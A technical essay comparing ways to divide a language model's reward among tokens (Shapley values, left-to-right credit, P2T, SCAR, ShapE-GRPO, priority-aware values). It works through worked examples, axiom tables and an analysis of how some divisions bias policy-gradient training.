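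Only one of the four characterizations begins with paths, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) overstates the problem when it objects that each such theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. In the other three, the straight line follows from the axioms, but accepting an axiom such as proportionality for embeddings is about as big a step as choosing the line directly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method.

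### P2T and the gradient at the end of the path

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, propose a faster gradient method called P2T, short for "process-to-token". It uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. A token's influence on its step is the drop in the step's score when a padding token, a filler symbol that almost never occurs inside a response, takes its place. This is leave-one-out credit with padding instead of a blank. P2T estimates it as

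$$I_i \approx (e_i - b) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} R(e),$$

where b is the embedding of the padding token. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a whole line, while P2T uses only its value at the finished text. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model therefore cover every token in the step.

In cost terms, P2T's estimate is a marginal-cost price. *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices Under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) places such prices in the same family as Aumann-Shapley prices. Like other marginal-cost prices, P2T's influences need not add up to the total. The table compares the methods on the two reward functions for "not bad", listing the credit for "not" first.

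| Method | With 6z₁z₂ | With 6z₁²z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right credit | −1, +3 | −1, +3 |
| Shapley value | +2, 0 | +2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | +2, 0 | +3, −1 |
| Leave-one-out | +5, +3 | +5, +3 |
| Gradient at the finished text | +5, +3 | +11, +3 |

The one-point estimate is exact in the first column, where the reward changes at a constant rate as either word moves alone. In the second column, the estimate for "not" is more than twice the word's actual influence. The estimate can also be far too small, as in the example where the output has gone flat.

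P2T then turns the influences into rewards. If the step's score is R_s, token i gets

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|},$$

where the sum covers the tokens in the step and η is 0.5 by default. The weights add up to 1, so the rewards of n tokens add up to (n + η)R_s. For "not bad", influences of 5 and 3 give rewards of 2.625 and 2.375, a total of 5 for a step that scored 2. The first term gives the full score to every token, as GRPO does with its shared weight. Only the second term divides anything, and by default it hands out half of the step's score. Wu and colleagues keep the first term on purpose, to limit the damage from noisy influence estimates.

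The absolute values remove the sign of each influence, so in a step with a positive score, a harmful token gets a larger reward than a neutral one. The weights also violate linearity. Suppose a helpfulness scorer gives two tokens 2 and 0 points, a safety scorer gives them −1 and 2, and the tokens don't interact. If we set η to 1 and look only at the second term, the tokens get 2 and 0 for helpfulness and 1/3 and 2/3 for safety, which add up to 7/3 and 2/3. Adding the two scores first gives the tokens 1 and 2 instead. A version in the paper that keeps the signs trained a slightly weaker model.

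### Tokens or phrases?

Every method so far starts from a fixed list of units. Cao and colleagues treat the choice between tokens, phrases and sentences as a setting that trades detail against computing time. Under a symmetric rule, this choice can also change the total credit a passage gets.

In the earlier example, three tokens earn a reward of 1 only together. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the first two have 2/3 between them. If we merge those two into a phrase, only two necessary units remain, and the phrase gets 1/2. Left-to-right credits are 0, 0 and 1 before the merger and 0 and 1 after it, so the phrase's credit is still the sum of its tokens' credits. Shapley credit can also change with the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. If a new tokenizer splits a necessary word into two tokens, the word's total credit can rise from 1/2 to 2/3 although the text hasn't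 changed.

More generally, consider an interaction term with k members, m of which are in the phrase. Before the merger the phrase's tokens get a fraction m/k of the term, and afterwards the phrase gets 1/(k − m + 1). The difference is

$$\frac{m}{k} - \frac{1}{k-m+1} = \frac{(m-1)(k-m)}{k(k-m+1)}.$$

This is 0 if m is 1 or k, so merging changes a phrase's total only when the phrase contains at least two members of an interaction but not all of them. That can't happen if the score has no interactions among three or more tokens.

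When such interactions exist, the choice of unit can reverse the sign of a passage's credit. Suppose a complete nine-token sentence lowers the score by 0.7, but the sentence and one later token together add 1 point. The sentence's Shapley credit is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2 if each token is a unit, and −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2 if the whole sentence is one unit. Its left-to-right credit is −0.7 in both cases.

The Owen value, which *SCAR* uses, partly solves this problem. If the parser pairs the first two of the three tokens, each gets a credit of 1/4, and these add up to the merged phrase's 1/2. We can then divide a phrase's credit among its tokens without changing its total, but the total still depends on how the parser groups the tokens.

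Economists have studied a similar problem with customers who order several units of a good. *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method* (Sprumont, 2005) analyzes a method that treats every unit as a separate player and charges each customer the sum of their units' Shapley values. Sprumont proves that this is the only method that satisfies additivity, the null-player axiom and No Merging or Splitting, a condition under which customers can't save money by dividing an order between two names or by pooling their orders. *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation* (Bahel and Trudeau, 2013) describes a customer who would pay 4 for two units, but only 10/3 in total after pretending to be two people.

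The condition doesn't cover every phrase, because Bahel and Trudeau define it only for orders that are perfect substitutes, where the cost depends on their total. This might fit the two copies of "very" in "very, very good", but it doesn't fit "not" and "bad". Pooling orders also differs from merging tokens. After two customers pool their orders, the method still uses the cost of supplying only one of the units, whereas merging two tokens into an all-or-nothing phrase discards the scores of texts that contain only one of them. If the first two of the three necessary tokens were interchangeable units, Sprumont's method would charge their joint owner 2/3, while the all-or-nothing phrase gets 1/2.

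No Merging or Splitting also rules out a fixed ranking of customers. Bahel and Trudeau note that a customer could "split" into one customer with a new name, so charges can't depend on names. A token can't change its place this way without changing the text, and if we split it, the pieces stay next to each other. Left-to-right credit can therefore be unaffected by segmentation without being symmetric. This result holds only for neighbouring tokens. If we treat "neither" and "nor" as one unit, we have to decide whether to place it at the first word or the second, and the credit of the words between them can depend on that decision.

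We would follow Sprumont's approach with text by computing Shapley values for single tokens and adding them within each phrase. An advertising example from Sun and Sundararajan supports working from small units. The price per click doubles for both search ads and website ads, while clicks on the much cheaper website ads rise from 100 to 10,000. Total spending increases by $299. If we analyze the two kinds separately and add the results, higher prices account for $150.50 of the increase. If we instead analyze the average price of all clicks, which fell, it accounts for about −$2,397.

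When text is divided into smaller units, their credits depend on more scores for broken sentences, and they still depend on the tokenizer. Aumann-Shapley prices don't depend on the choice of units because they treat goods as infinitely divisible. Text could be divided into single letters, but a reward model's scores for words with missing letters would probably reflect the misspellings more than the meaning of the words.

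## When is it justified to let order decide the credit?

Left-to-right credit satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except symmetry, which requires equal credit for two tokens that add the same value to every coalition. Order can decide the credit only if we give up symmetry. We therefore need to know which rules satisfy the remaining axioms, and whether anything about writing or scoring text justifies accepting them.

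### The rules that remain without symmetry

A 1988 theorem by the game theorist Robert Weber adds monotonicity to full allocation, linearity and the null-player axiom. Monotonicity, which cost theorists call positivity, means that if adding tokens never lowers the score, no token gets negative credit. The rules that satisfy all four axioms are exactly the random-order values, which average a token's marginal contributions over some probability distribution on orders.

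Each axiom narrows the choice. Linearity makes a token's credit a weighted sum of coalition values. The null-player axiom forces these values to enter in pairs, so the credit becomes a weighted sum of marginal contributions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p_i(S)\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

Monotonicity rules out negative weights. Suppose a score is 1 for every coalition containing all of S and at least one more token, and 0 otherwise. Adding tokens never lowers this score, and token i changes it only by joining exactly S. The token's credit is therefore the weight p_i(S), which can't be negative under monotonicity.

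Full allocation requires v(T) to cancel when we add up all the credits, for every coalition T between the empty text and the full response. This gives

$$\sum_{i \in T} p_i(T \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{j \notin T} p_j(T).$$

The left side is the weight on the steps into T, and the right side is the weight on the steps out of it. The weights form a flow that starts at the empty text, gains one token at each step and reaches the full response without loss. We can split this flow into paths, each of which is an order of adding the tokens. A path's share of the flow is the probability of that order.

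Gevaert and Saeys state that a weighted average of marginal contributions allocates the full reward if and only if it is a random-order value. *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) derives the same result from the Krein–Milman theorem, by which a convex set can be rebuilt from its corner points, in this case the single orders.

For the two-token reply "not bad", the only number left to choose is p, the probability that "not" joins before "bad". The credits are 5 − 6p for "not" and 6p − 3 for "bad". Every p from 0 to 1 satisfies Weber's four axioms, so the credit for "bad" can be anything from −3 to +3.

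The tokens "not" and "bad" score −1 and −3 alone, so symmetry doesn't require them to get equal credit. Symmetry still sets p to 1/2, because a random-order value uses the same distribution over orders for every score. If another scorer rewards two tokens only when both are present, symmetry requires equal credit for them, and only p = 1/2 gives it. Anyone who thinks a pair of brackets should split such a reward unequally can therefore also reject the Shapley values of "not bad".

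We could instead keep symmetry and drop full allocation. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) describes this alternative, a family of rules called semivalues. Leave-one-out credit is a semivalue, and the Shapley value is the only rule that is both a semivalue and a random-order value.

### When some orders are impossible

One reason to treat units unequally is that some can't be present without others. Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern extended the Shapley value to this case in 1992. As Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019) restate the result in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, if unit B must precede unit A, then any coalition that contains A must also contain B, and coalitions that break such a constraint are not assigned a value. The Faigle–Kern value averages marginal contributions equally over the orders that respect every constraint.

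Suppose a proof consists of two lemmas and a conclusion. Either lemma alone earns 0.4 points, and adding the other earns nothing more. The conclusion earns 0.6 points only if at least one lemma supports it. If the conclusion must come after both lemmas but the lemmas can come in either order, two orders are feasible.

| Rule | First lemma | Second lemma | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right credit | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
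| Faigle–Kern value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The Faigle–Kern value treats the lemmas alike, as the Shapley value does. The two values give the conclusion different credit because the Shapley value also counts the orders in which the conclusion comes first and gets no credit.

The usual symmetry axiom doesn't work under such constraints, since swapping two units can turn a feasible coalition into an infeasible one. Faigle and Kern replaced it with an axiom based on hierarchical strength, the fraction of feasible orders in which a unit arrives last among the members of a coalition. If a reward appears only when the whole coalition is present, the members must share it in proportion to their strengths. Without constraints, all strengths are equal, so the members get equal shares.

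Suppose each token of a response can join a coalition only after all the tokens before it. The feasible coalitions are then the prefixes, and the only feasible order is left to right, so left-to-right credit is the only random-order value that remains.

This argument has a weak point, because a rule could score only prefixes and still share the credit, for example by splitting each increase in the score equally among all the tokens written so far. If an opening and a closing bracket earn 1 point only when both are present, each would get 1/2. That rule is linear, and its credits add up to the reward. Faigle and Kern exclude it through hierarchical strength, which gives the closing bracket the whole point because it comes last in the only feasible order.

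The null-player axiom also excludes the equal split if we apply it only to prefixes. The opening bracket doesn't change the score when it is added, and there is no other coalition in which it could matter. But someone who believes the opening bracket earned half the point will see this as a reason to reject the axiom in that form.

The constraint on order justifies left-to-right credit only if we also accept that credit belongs to the step where the value changes. This is easier to accept when the value is the continuation value, because the value then rises as soon as the model writes an opening bracket that makes the closing one likely.

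### Priorities that are less than absolute

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, combine precedence constraints with a weight for each unit. Their examples come mainly from paying for training data, where one data set may be a copy of another or carry more legal risk. The probability of an order π of n units is

$$P(\pi) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{w_t}{m_t}$$

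if the order respects the constraints, and 0 otherwise. Here w_t is the weight of the unit in place t. The candidates for that place are those of the first t units that the constraints would allow to come last among them, and m_t is the candidates' average weight. A unit with a larger weight tends to come later. If all weights are equal, every factor is 1, which gives the Faigle–Kern value.

If nothing constrains the order of "not" and "bad" and we give "bad" twice the weight, "bad" joins last two times in three, and each word gets +1. As the weight of "bad" rises from near zero towards infinity, its credit rises from −3 to +3. Lee and colleagues recommend varying one weight like this, which they call priority sweeping, to find out which tokens have unstable credit. Sweeping has no effect if tokens can join only in the order written, because each place then has only one candidate and every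 factor in the formula is 1.

Their axioms for precedence-respecting values are Weber's four plus "maximal support". Suppose a reward appears once a feasible coalition is complete. Under maximal support, a member gets none of it if another member has to come later. When the coalition is a prefix, its last token therefore gets the whole reward, as it does under hierarchical strength.

In a follow-up, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, penalize violations of order instead of forbidding them. When all units have equal weight, the probability of an order is

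$$P(\pi) \;\propto\; e^{-\beta V(\pi)},$$

where V(π) is the total strength of the priorities that the order breaks and β sets the penalty. Unlike strict constraints, these priorities can form a cycle, as when people prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose "not" has a priority of strength 1 over "bad". With β = 0, the credits for "not" and "bad" are their Shapley values, 2 and 0. With β = 1, "not" comes first 73% of the time, and the credits are 0.61 and 1.39. With β = 3, they are −0.72 and 2.72, close to left-to-right credit.

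The paper recommends reporting credits for a range of β values instead of tuning β, because the credits are usually the end product and no later result can show which value was best. This advice suits someone who uses token credits for diagnosis. When the credits are used to train a model, the model's later performance provides a way to compare values of β.

The same paper gives a concrete argument against symmetry, the copier attack. If one contributor copies another's work exactly, the Shapley value gives both the same credit. With one original and three copies, each gets a quarter of the reward, so three quarters goes to copies. If the order always puts the original first, the original gets the whole reward. The same problem arises when a response apologizes four times and one apology is enough.

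### Causes before effects

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) drop symmetry to explain a model's predictions. They divide each prediction among the model's input features, such as a person's age and education. Symmetry gives equal credit to two equally informative features, but when one fully determines the other, we may want to give all the credit to the cause.

Asymmetric Shapley values are random-order values whose distribution over orders reflects what we know about causes. The "distal" version puts known causes before their effects, and the "proximate" version puts effects first. If we know the complete causal structure, only one order may remain. Monotonicity is needed to single out these values, in addition to the three axioms that Frye and colleagues describe as sufficient (full allocation, linearity and the null-player axiom), because adding two brackets,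 removing them and adding them again also satisfies those three.

An experiment by Frye and colleagues with US census data shows how much the order can change a feature's credit. A neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 85% accuracy. Under the ordinary Shapley value, sex got relatively little credit. The researchers then put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include marital status and occupation. Sex then got the most credit of any feature, about 3 percentage points of accuracy, because it helps predict several of the later features. Both figures are correct, but the larger one includes the influence of sex through marital status and occupation, part of which the ordinary Shapley value credits to those features.

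Tokens also have a causal order, since each one affects which tokens the model writes next. Frye and colleagues define v(S) as the expected prediction given the features in S. If we replace the prediction with the reward and the features with tokens, v of a prefix is its continuation value. When causes must come before their effects, the only order left is the one in which the tokens were written, so a token's asymmetric Shapley value is its advantage.

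Using prefixes alone also avoids confusing effects with evidence. The model draws each token from probabilities that depend only on the prefix. The expected reward is therefore the same whether we see that the model wrote a certain prefix or force it to write that prefix, which isn't true of other coalitions.

Suppose a model opens with "not" or "so" equally often, then writes "bad" 90% of the time after "not" and 10% of the time after "so". If we learn only that the second word is "bad", the probability that the first was "not" rises from 50% to 90%. A Shapley value based on conditional expectations of the reward would therefore credit "bad" partly as evidence about the first word, which it couldn't have influenced.

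Allowing fewer orders can also reduce computation. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) study data in which one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. They show that for models as simple as decision trees, asymmetric Shapley values can be computed exactly in a manageable amount of time, while there is probably no efficient way to compute ordinary Shapley values exactly.

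Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, criticize asymmetric Shapley values in anti-causal settings, where the quantity we want to predict is a cause of the features. Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both the meal and the disease raise blood sugar. The ordinary Shapley value counts a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because the meal could also explain a high reading. If we put breakfast before blood sugar in the order, breakfast gets zero credit, which is sensible because breakfast alone doesn't help predict the disease.

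Putting causes first can give an informative feature no credit. If X affects M, and M affects the target, X comes first and gets credit for everything it reveals about the target. If the target instead affects M, and M affects X, then M comes first. X adds no information about the target beyond what M provides, so it gets zero, even though X alone is still informative. Martin and Haufe consider this inconsistent. They test a modified version of the method because their target is the true outcome rather than a model's prediction. Their own alternative treats both cases alike, but its credits need not add up to the full amount being divided.

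The scorer computes the reward from the tokens, so this criticism doesn't apply when we divide a reward, but it does apply when someone uses token credits to find out what caused a text. Suppose a monitor estimates whether a model had seen a leaked answer. An early sentence reveals the leak, and a later sentence repeats it. Left-to-right credit gives the later sentence zero, but that doesn't mean the sentence is harmless, because the monitor would have detected the leak from it alone.

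### The scorer can read any selection of words

The case for precedence depends on some coalitions of tokens being impossible. A model that writes from left to right can't produce a second word without a first, but a reward model can score the second word alone. For example, we can blank out "not", run the reward model on "bad" and get a score of −3. The constraint comes from the writing process, and nothing about the reward model requires us to exclude that score.

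A reward model has the finished text from the start, and its final score depends on all the tokens, even if it processes them from left to right internally, as many do. So if we want to know which words affect the score, we have no special reason to assign credit in the order the words were written.

Frye and colleagues similarly distinguish their work from research on a model's own calculation. In that calculation, the features all feed into the prediction and none causes another, so the ordinary Shapley value is enough. Frye and colleagues' values add causal structure from the data. A language model's choice of tokens corresponds to their data, and the reward model corresponds to the calculation.

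This argument shows that symmetric credit is possible for a scorer, but scores of text with gaps may still be unreliable.

### When rearranging the words changes the score

So far, "order" has meant the order in which we add tokens to the calculation. It can also mean the arrangement of the words in the text, as in "not bad" and "bad not". Swapping two tokens in the text usually changes what a response means. *ShapE-GRPO* argues that tokens are therefore not like the players in Shapley's theory, and that this weakens the justification for using the Shapley value to give them credit.

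Shapley's theorem can still apply to tokens despite this objection. It requires only that every set of players has one value, and every set of tokens has exactly one score if we always keep the tokens in their original positions. The theorem can't settle whether symmetry is a sensible requirement for tokens, which remains in doubt.

Game theorists have also studied games in which the order of the players affects the value. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (Szczepański, 2015) gives algorithms for two extensions of the Shapley value to such games. One, the Nowak–Radzik value, adds each new player at the end of the order and averages over all orders.

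Suppose the scorer gives "bad not" −2. When "bad" comes first, it contributes −3 and "not" contributes +1. When "not" comes first, it contributes −1 and "bad" contributes +3. Each word's contributions average 0, so the credits sum to 0, the average score of the two arrangements, instead of the reply's reward of +2. This rule might help us judge a set of words before anyone has arranged them, but it doesn't divide the reward of a particular response.

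*Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) still allocates all the credit, and does so by adding players. Each word has one player for its presence and another for its position. When some position players are missing, the method shuffles the words they would hold in place and averages the resulting scores. The Shapley axioms still hold for the larger set of players.

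For "not bad", fixing either position fixes the other too, so the word order is random only when both position players are missing. If "bad not" scores −2, the credits are +1.83 for the presence of "not", −0.17 for the presence of "bad", and +0.17 for each position, which sum to +2. If the scorer ignored word order, both position players would get zero credit.

Lu and Datta tested the method on three networks that detect repeated symbols in a sequence of eight. The first detects a repeat in the first two places, the second a repeat in any neighbouring places, and the third a repeat anywhere. On sequences that begin with a repeat, ordinary Shapley values split the credit between the two matching symbols for all three networks, while the position credits differed from one network to another.

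In language tasks, the method showed that BERT, a widely used language model, relied on which words two sentences shared and hardly at all on word order. It could treat "the lawyers visited the doctors" as following from "the doctors visited the lawyers". It also failed to learn that a negation should come before the adjective it negates. For someone checking whether a reward model handles "not bad" correctly, such a finding may be more useful than any division of the reward between the two words.

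Giving credit to positions doesn't help us choose an order in which to add the tokens. Lu and Datta treat both words and their positions as players, and average over all orders of adding them. If we instead added them from left to right, we would have to choose whether to add a word's position before or after the word.

### Rewards that ignore order

Some rewards don't depend on order. *ShapE-GRPO* studies a model that answers a prompt with several candidates, such as films to watch or solutions to a programming problem. The user picks the best one, so the list earns the score of its best item. Standard GRPO gives every token in the list the same weight, so poor candidates share the credit for a good one.

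Suppose three items score 5, 4 and 3, so the list earns 5. All three items reach 3 points, so each gets a third of those. Two items reach 4 and share the next point. Only the best item reaches 5, and it gets the last point alone. The Shapley credits are therefore 2.5, 1.5 and 1. This is the same calculation as for sharing the cost of a runway, which depends on the largest aircraft. For K items with scores sorted from highest to lowest, the item in place j gets

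$$\phi_{(j)} = \sum_{k=j}^{K} \frac{R_{(k)} - R_{(k+1)}}{k},$$

where R₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest score and R₍K+1₎ is 0. A general Shapley value needs the scores of all 2ᴷ coalitions, but this formula needs only the K individual scores.

| Rule | Item scoring 5 | Item scoring 4 | Item scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for every item | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Left-to-right credit, best item first | 5 | 0 | 0 |
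| Left-to-right credit, best item last | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Left-to-right credit gives the best item 5 or 1 depending on its place in the list, although the user's reward is the same either way. When the list starts with the weakest item, that item gets the most credit. If the credits are meant to rank the items by quality, letting order decide them is a mistake.

*ShapE-GRPO* multiplies each item's Shapley credit by the number of items and gives the result to every token of that item. In the example, the tokens get 7.5, 4.5 or 3. These average 5, so if the items are equally long, the total over all tokens is the same as under GRPO. Any reasoning that comes with the list still gets the full reward. If candidates are either right or wrong and m of the K are right, each right one gets K/m and each wrong one gets 0. The method then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation,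 as GRPO does, so when rewards are never negative, a candidate that scores 0 never gets a positive weight.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, which was trained to write four candidates per prompt. They compared the method with GRPO and with "winner takes all", which rewards only the best candidate, or splits the reward if several tie for best.

| Task and measure | Before training | GRPO | Winner takes all | *ShapE-GRPO* |
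|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper summaries (0 to 1) | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Programming (share solved) | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Films, with the user's past ratings (0 to 5) | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Films, without past ratings (0 to 5) | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

The Shapley version scored highest on every task, though by very different margins. On summaries it beat GRPO by 0.014, measured on 100 papers with GPT-5.2 as the judge. On programming it solved 18 more problems out of 400 than GRPO did. On films with past ratings, it also levelled off sooner, after about 160 training steps compared with about 240 for GRPO. This task counts a film the user never rated as 0, so the model partly learns to suggest films the user has probably seen.

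These results favour Shapley credit over a shared reward, but they don't include a comparison between Shapley and left-to-right credit. Winner takes all gives the same credits as left-to-right credit when the best item comes first, but different credits when the list gradually improves up to that item.

### Two copies of the right answer

If a list contains the same correct solution twice and earns a reward of 1, left-to-right credit gives the first copy 1 and the second 0, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2, as with the two apologies. The zero is correct because the second copy added nothing to the reward. *ShapE-GRPO* stops wrong candidates from getting credit for a right one, but it doesn't stop duplicates from doing so, which is the copier attack again. Its prompts include an instruction to write distinct candidates, which should make exact copies less common.

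Near-copies are harder to prevent. The paper opens with a user who wants to visit places near Seattle. A user who dislikes the outdoors will reject a list of three national parks, and a tour of the Boeing factory would broaden the choice. To check which rule favours the broader list, suppose 70% of users like only parks and 30% like only factory tours, and a list of two places earns a reward of 1 if the user likes either place. The table gives the expected credits.

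| List | Expected reward | Shapley value | Left-to-right credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, then another park | 0.7 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.7, 0 |
| Park, then the factory tour | 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 |

The second park gets a Shapley credit of 0.35, more than the factory tour's 0.3, even though the tour raises the expected reward by 0.3 and the second park doesn't raise it at all. The Shapley credits do differ between the two lists, but mostly for the first park, which both lists include. Left-to-right credit assigns the difference to the second item, where the model chose between another park and the tour.

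Credit can depend on order even when the reward ignores it, because the model chose the second item after it had written the first. Left-to-right credit fits when the aim is to judge each choice at the moment the model made it, while symmetric credit fits a comparison of the finished items.

### Which axioms each rule satisfies

In the table below, v is a fixed set of scores, and the empty text scores 0. Monotonicity is meant in Weber's sense. The row "add, remove and add again" refers to the bracket procedure that produced credits of −1 and +2. The last column shows whether a token's credit can change when only the tokens after it change, which matters when the credits are used to train a model.

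| Rule | Full allocation | Linearity | Null player | Monotonicity | Symmetry | Depends on later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faigle–Kern and priority-aware values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Yes, unless only the written order is feasible |
| Owen value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only within a group | Yes |
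| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal share for every token | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full reward for every token | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add, remove and add again | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

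## When does the division distort the training signal?

Later tokens can change a token's Shapley value but not its left-to-right credit. Methods such as PPO usually treat credits as rewards and update the choice of each token with its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token to the end. This sum leaves out the credits of earlier tokens, so if the current choice changes those credits, as it can with Shapley values, the update misses part of the choice's effect.

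Papers on token credits often use one of two results to argue that dividing the reward doesn't change which model is best. Potential-based shaping restricts the form of each credit, while return equivalence requires only that the credits have the right total. Credits with the right total can still train a model to prefer the worse of two replies.

### Potential-based shaping

Shaping means adding extra rewards along the way so that a program learns faster. It can go wrong. In one well-known case, a program that earned extra reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to extra rewards of the wrong form. The safe form is

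$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s is the state before an action and s′ the state after it. The potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and γ is a discount factor, usually 1 for language models. When γ is 1, a loop ends where it started, so its extra rewards cancel. Adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are optimal, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Other extra rewards can change the optimal policies unless we know more about the task.

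A text can't loop, because every token makes the prefix longer. The important condition for text is that the extra reward for a token depends only on the prefixes before and after that token is added.

The credits in *RED* have this form. The potential of an unfinished text is its reward-model score, and the potential of a finished response is 0. Without shaping, "not" gets 0 and "bad" gets the full reward of 2. The potentials of the empty text and of "not" are 0 and −1, so shaping adds −1 to the reward for "not" and +1 to the reward for "bad". The totals are −1 and +3, which are the left-to-right credits. If the finished response kept its score as its potential, "bad" would get 5, because the calculation would count the reward twice.

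The proof in *RED* also covers the individual updates. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the expected reward-to-go of a particular next token and the average over all next tokens, so the difference between them, the advantage, stays the same. Suppose again that after "not" the model writes "bad" nine times in ten and "good" once in ten. The average reward-to-go at that point is 1.6 without shaping and 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 with it. The advantage of "bad" is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 without shaping and 3 − 2.6 = 0.4 with it.

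This guarantee holds exactly only if the shaping and the training use the same discount factor, γ. When γ is below 1, using the plain difference in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), instead of the safe form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), gives every token an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′). This favours prolonging text that scores well.

### Return equivalence

The second result comes from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), whose method credits each step with the change in a predicted reward. *RUDDER* calls two tasks return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Two such tasks have the same optimal policies, because an optimal policy is one that maximizes expected total reward.

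Any rule that allocates the full reward meets this condition, including the Shapley value, equal shares, and even a rule that gives the whole reward to one randomly chosen token.

Cao and colleagues state that *SCAR* preserves the optimal policy through potential-based shaping. In their proof, they set out to show that the Shapley credits differ from the original rewards by a change in potential, but they show only that the credits add up to the original reward. This correctly proves return equivalence but doesn't establish potential-based shaping.

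In the earlier examples, the Shapley value of "not" is +2 in "not bad" and −3 in "not good". No potential can produce both credits, because it would have to give the prefix "not" two different values depending on a word the model hasn't written yet.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap in a more general proof. The proof covers methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions from tokens, including the Shapley value, and defines the potential of a prefix as the running total of its tokens' credits. But each credit depends on the whole text, so the running total isn't a function of the prefix alone.

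### What reward-to-go leaves out

Let c_s be the credit of the token at position s, and let g_t be the gradient ∇ log p_t that makes the token at position t more likely. If the credits sum to the reward, the exact update is the average of

$$\sum_t g_t \left( \sum_{s<t} c_s + \sum_{s \ge t} c_s \right).$$

Reward-to-go keeps only the second inner sum. Suppose the credits before position t depend only on the tokens before position t. Their sum is then a fixed number k when the model chooses its next token a, and the omitted term averages to

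$$k \sum_a p(a)\, \nabla \log p(a) = k \sum_a \nabla p(a) = k\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Leaving the term out removes noise without biasing the update, as long as the earlier credits don't depend on a. If they do, their sum is k(a), which we can't move outside the sum over tokens. The omitted term then generally has a nonzero average, so the update is biased.

Suppose a model always opens with "not" and then chooses between "bad", for a reward of 2, and "good", for a reward of −2. Let p be the probability of "bad". The expected reward is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, so its slope in p is 4, the gap between the two rewards. When we train with reward-to-go, the average update is instead proportional to the gap between the rewards-to-go of "bad" and "good".

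Left-to-right credit gives +3 to "bad" and −1 to "good", which is the correct gap of 4. The Shapley value gives 0 to "bad" and +1 to "good", a gap of −1. Training therefore makes "good" more likely at every value of p, until the model nearly always writes the reply that scores −2. The expected total of the Shapley credits is still 4p − 2, which is highest when the model always writes "bad". The return-equivalence theorem is true, but training with reward-to-go doesn't follow the gradient of the theorem's objective.

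The missing 5 points are in the credit for "not", which is +2 or −3 depending on the next word. The first token of a response doesn't have this problem, since its reward-to-go includes every token's credit.

When *SCAR* divides only a fraction α of the reward, the reward-to-go values after "not", ignoring the penalty for diverging from the reference model, are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{“bad”:} &\quad \alpha \cdot 0 + (1-\alpha)\cdot 2 = 2 - 2\alpha, \\
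\text{“good”:} &\quad \alpha \cdot 1 + (1-\alpha)\cdot(-2) = 3\alpha - 2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The gap is 4 − 5α. Cao and colleagues used two settings, α = 0.8 and α = 1. At α = 0.8, both words get 0.4, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. At α = 1, the gap is −1.

The film scores are invented, so the calculation shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often. The method in *SCAR* reached higher rewards than training on the undivided reward, which suggests that correct signals outweighed any reversed ones in those runs.

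PPO's critic doesn't correct the bias, because training subtracts the same prediction whichever token the model wrote. With Shapley credits and the 90% odds, the correct prediction after "not" is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. "Bad" then gets −0.1 and "good" gets +0.9, so the gap between "bad" and "good" is still −0.1 − 0.9 = −1.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues come close to this point in their appendix. They call a division causal if the expected reward at each step depends only on what has happened up to that step. Their example of a non-causal rule is look-ahead advice, a kind of reward shaping in which each reward depends on the next action. They warn that it "cannot be directly used for selecting the optimal action".

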